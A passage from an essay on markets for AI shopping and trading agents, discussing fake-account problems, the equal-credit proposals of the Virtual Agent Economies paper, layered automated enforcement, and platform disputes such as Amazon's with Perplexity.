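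Firms need a different check because iris scans identify only people, and a company can set up subsidiaries cheaply. A marketplace could treat companies with the same owner as one principal, much as the FIA counts Formula One work done by a team's sister companies toward the team's cost cap. The marketplace would need reliable ownership records, which many countries do not make public.

### Proposals for agent markets

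In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to form their own economy and trade with each other faster than people can supervise. They compare this to high-speed trading and predict "high-frequency negotiation", with principals paying for ever faster bargaining. They suggest that the extra computing could be seen as a way to build consensus, but that is a generous description when both sides buy it. If two agents are dividing a gain of $40 and each spends $5 on computing without changing the price, their principals share only $30.

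Their main remedy for inequality is to give every user the same amount of a special currency, which agents would spend on shared resources such as computing time or priority in a queue. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered a division fair if nobody would swap their share for anyone else's. Suppose two users want the same holiday flat, which is worth 30 credits to the first and 50 to the second. The second user's agent could pay the first user's agent 40 credits to withdraw. The second user would get the flat, and the first would have 40 more credits to spend on something that matters more to them.

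Equal budgets cap what each user can spend, which encourages users to compete by getting better agents instead. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent may bid more effectively. In the example, a skilled negotiator might get the flat for 31 credits instead of 40. Rich users could also buy credits from poor ones unless the operator restricted the exchange of credits for ordinary money.

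The plan also depends on solving the identity problem, because someone with 100 fake accounts would receive 100 budgets. The paper proposes proof of personhood, along with tamper-evident credentials that record an agent's past conduct. The credentials would help only if agents could not discard a bad record. But the paper also describes an identifier for temporary agents that needs no registration, so an agent with a bad record could take a new one. The paper notes that a law could forbid trade with unregistered agents, which would make switching identifiers harder.

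Enforcement would have three levels. AI overseers would watch the market and flag suspicious behaviour, a second automated system could freeze accounts or transactions, and human experts would decide the hardest cases. Automation seems unavoidable at the speed agents act, but mistaken freezes could be harmful. In a contest where the first to act wins, an agent frozen for a minute may lose even if the overseer then clears it. The paper recommends small trials, such as managing a university campus's energy supply, before wider use.

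### Rules that shut out competitors

The main objection to letting platforms set such rules is that they may use them against rivals. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to stifle competition, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements, Law360 reports. Amazon does stand to lose from agents that go straight to a product, since they don't look at advertisements. eBay's robots.txt file blocks several AI companies by name, including Perplexity, according to EcommerceBytes' *eBay Bans AI Shopping Agents, Updates Arbitration Provision*.

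The platforms also have legitimate reasons for caution. Amazon says Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details, though Meta says the assistant cannot see passwords. Amazon also argues that an outside service should respect a shop's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps should with restaurants. But this argument would justify excluding any agent, even one that did no harm to shoppers or sellers.

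Tomašev and colleagues want open technical standards so that agents from any developer can trade on any platform, and they warn against "walled gardens". A common standard would let an outside agent communicate with Amazon, but it would not oblige Amazon to deal with that agent. Getting Amazon to do so would take a law, or pressure from sellers and shoppers who could go elsewhere.

If platforms use identification mainly to keep agents out, they also give developers a reason to disguise their agents as ordinary browsers, which may get them through. The platforms then cannot enforce even a reasonable limit on searches or orders. A platform that wants agents to identify themselves has to offer something in return, such as guaranteed access for any agent that stays within published limits.
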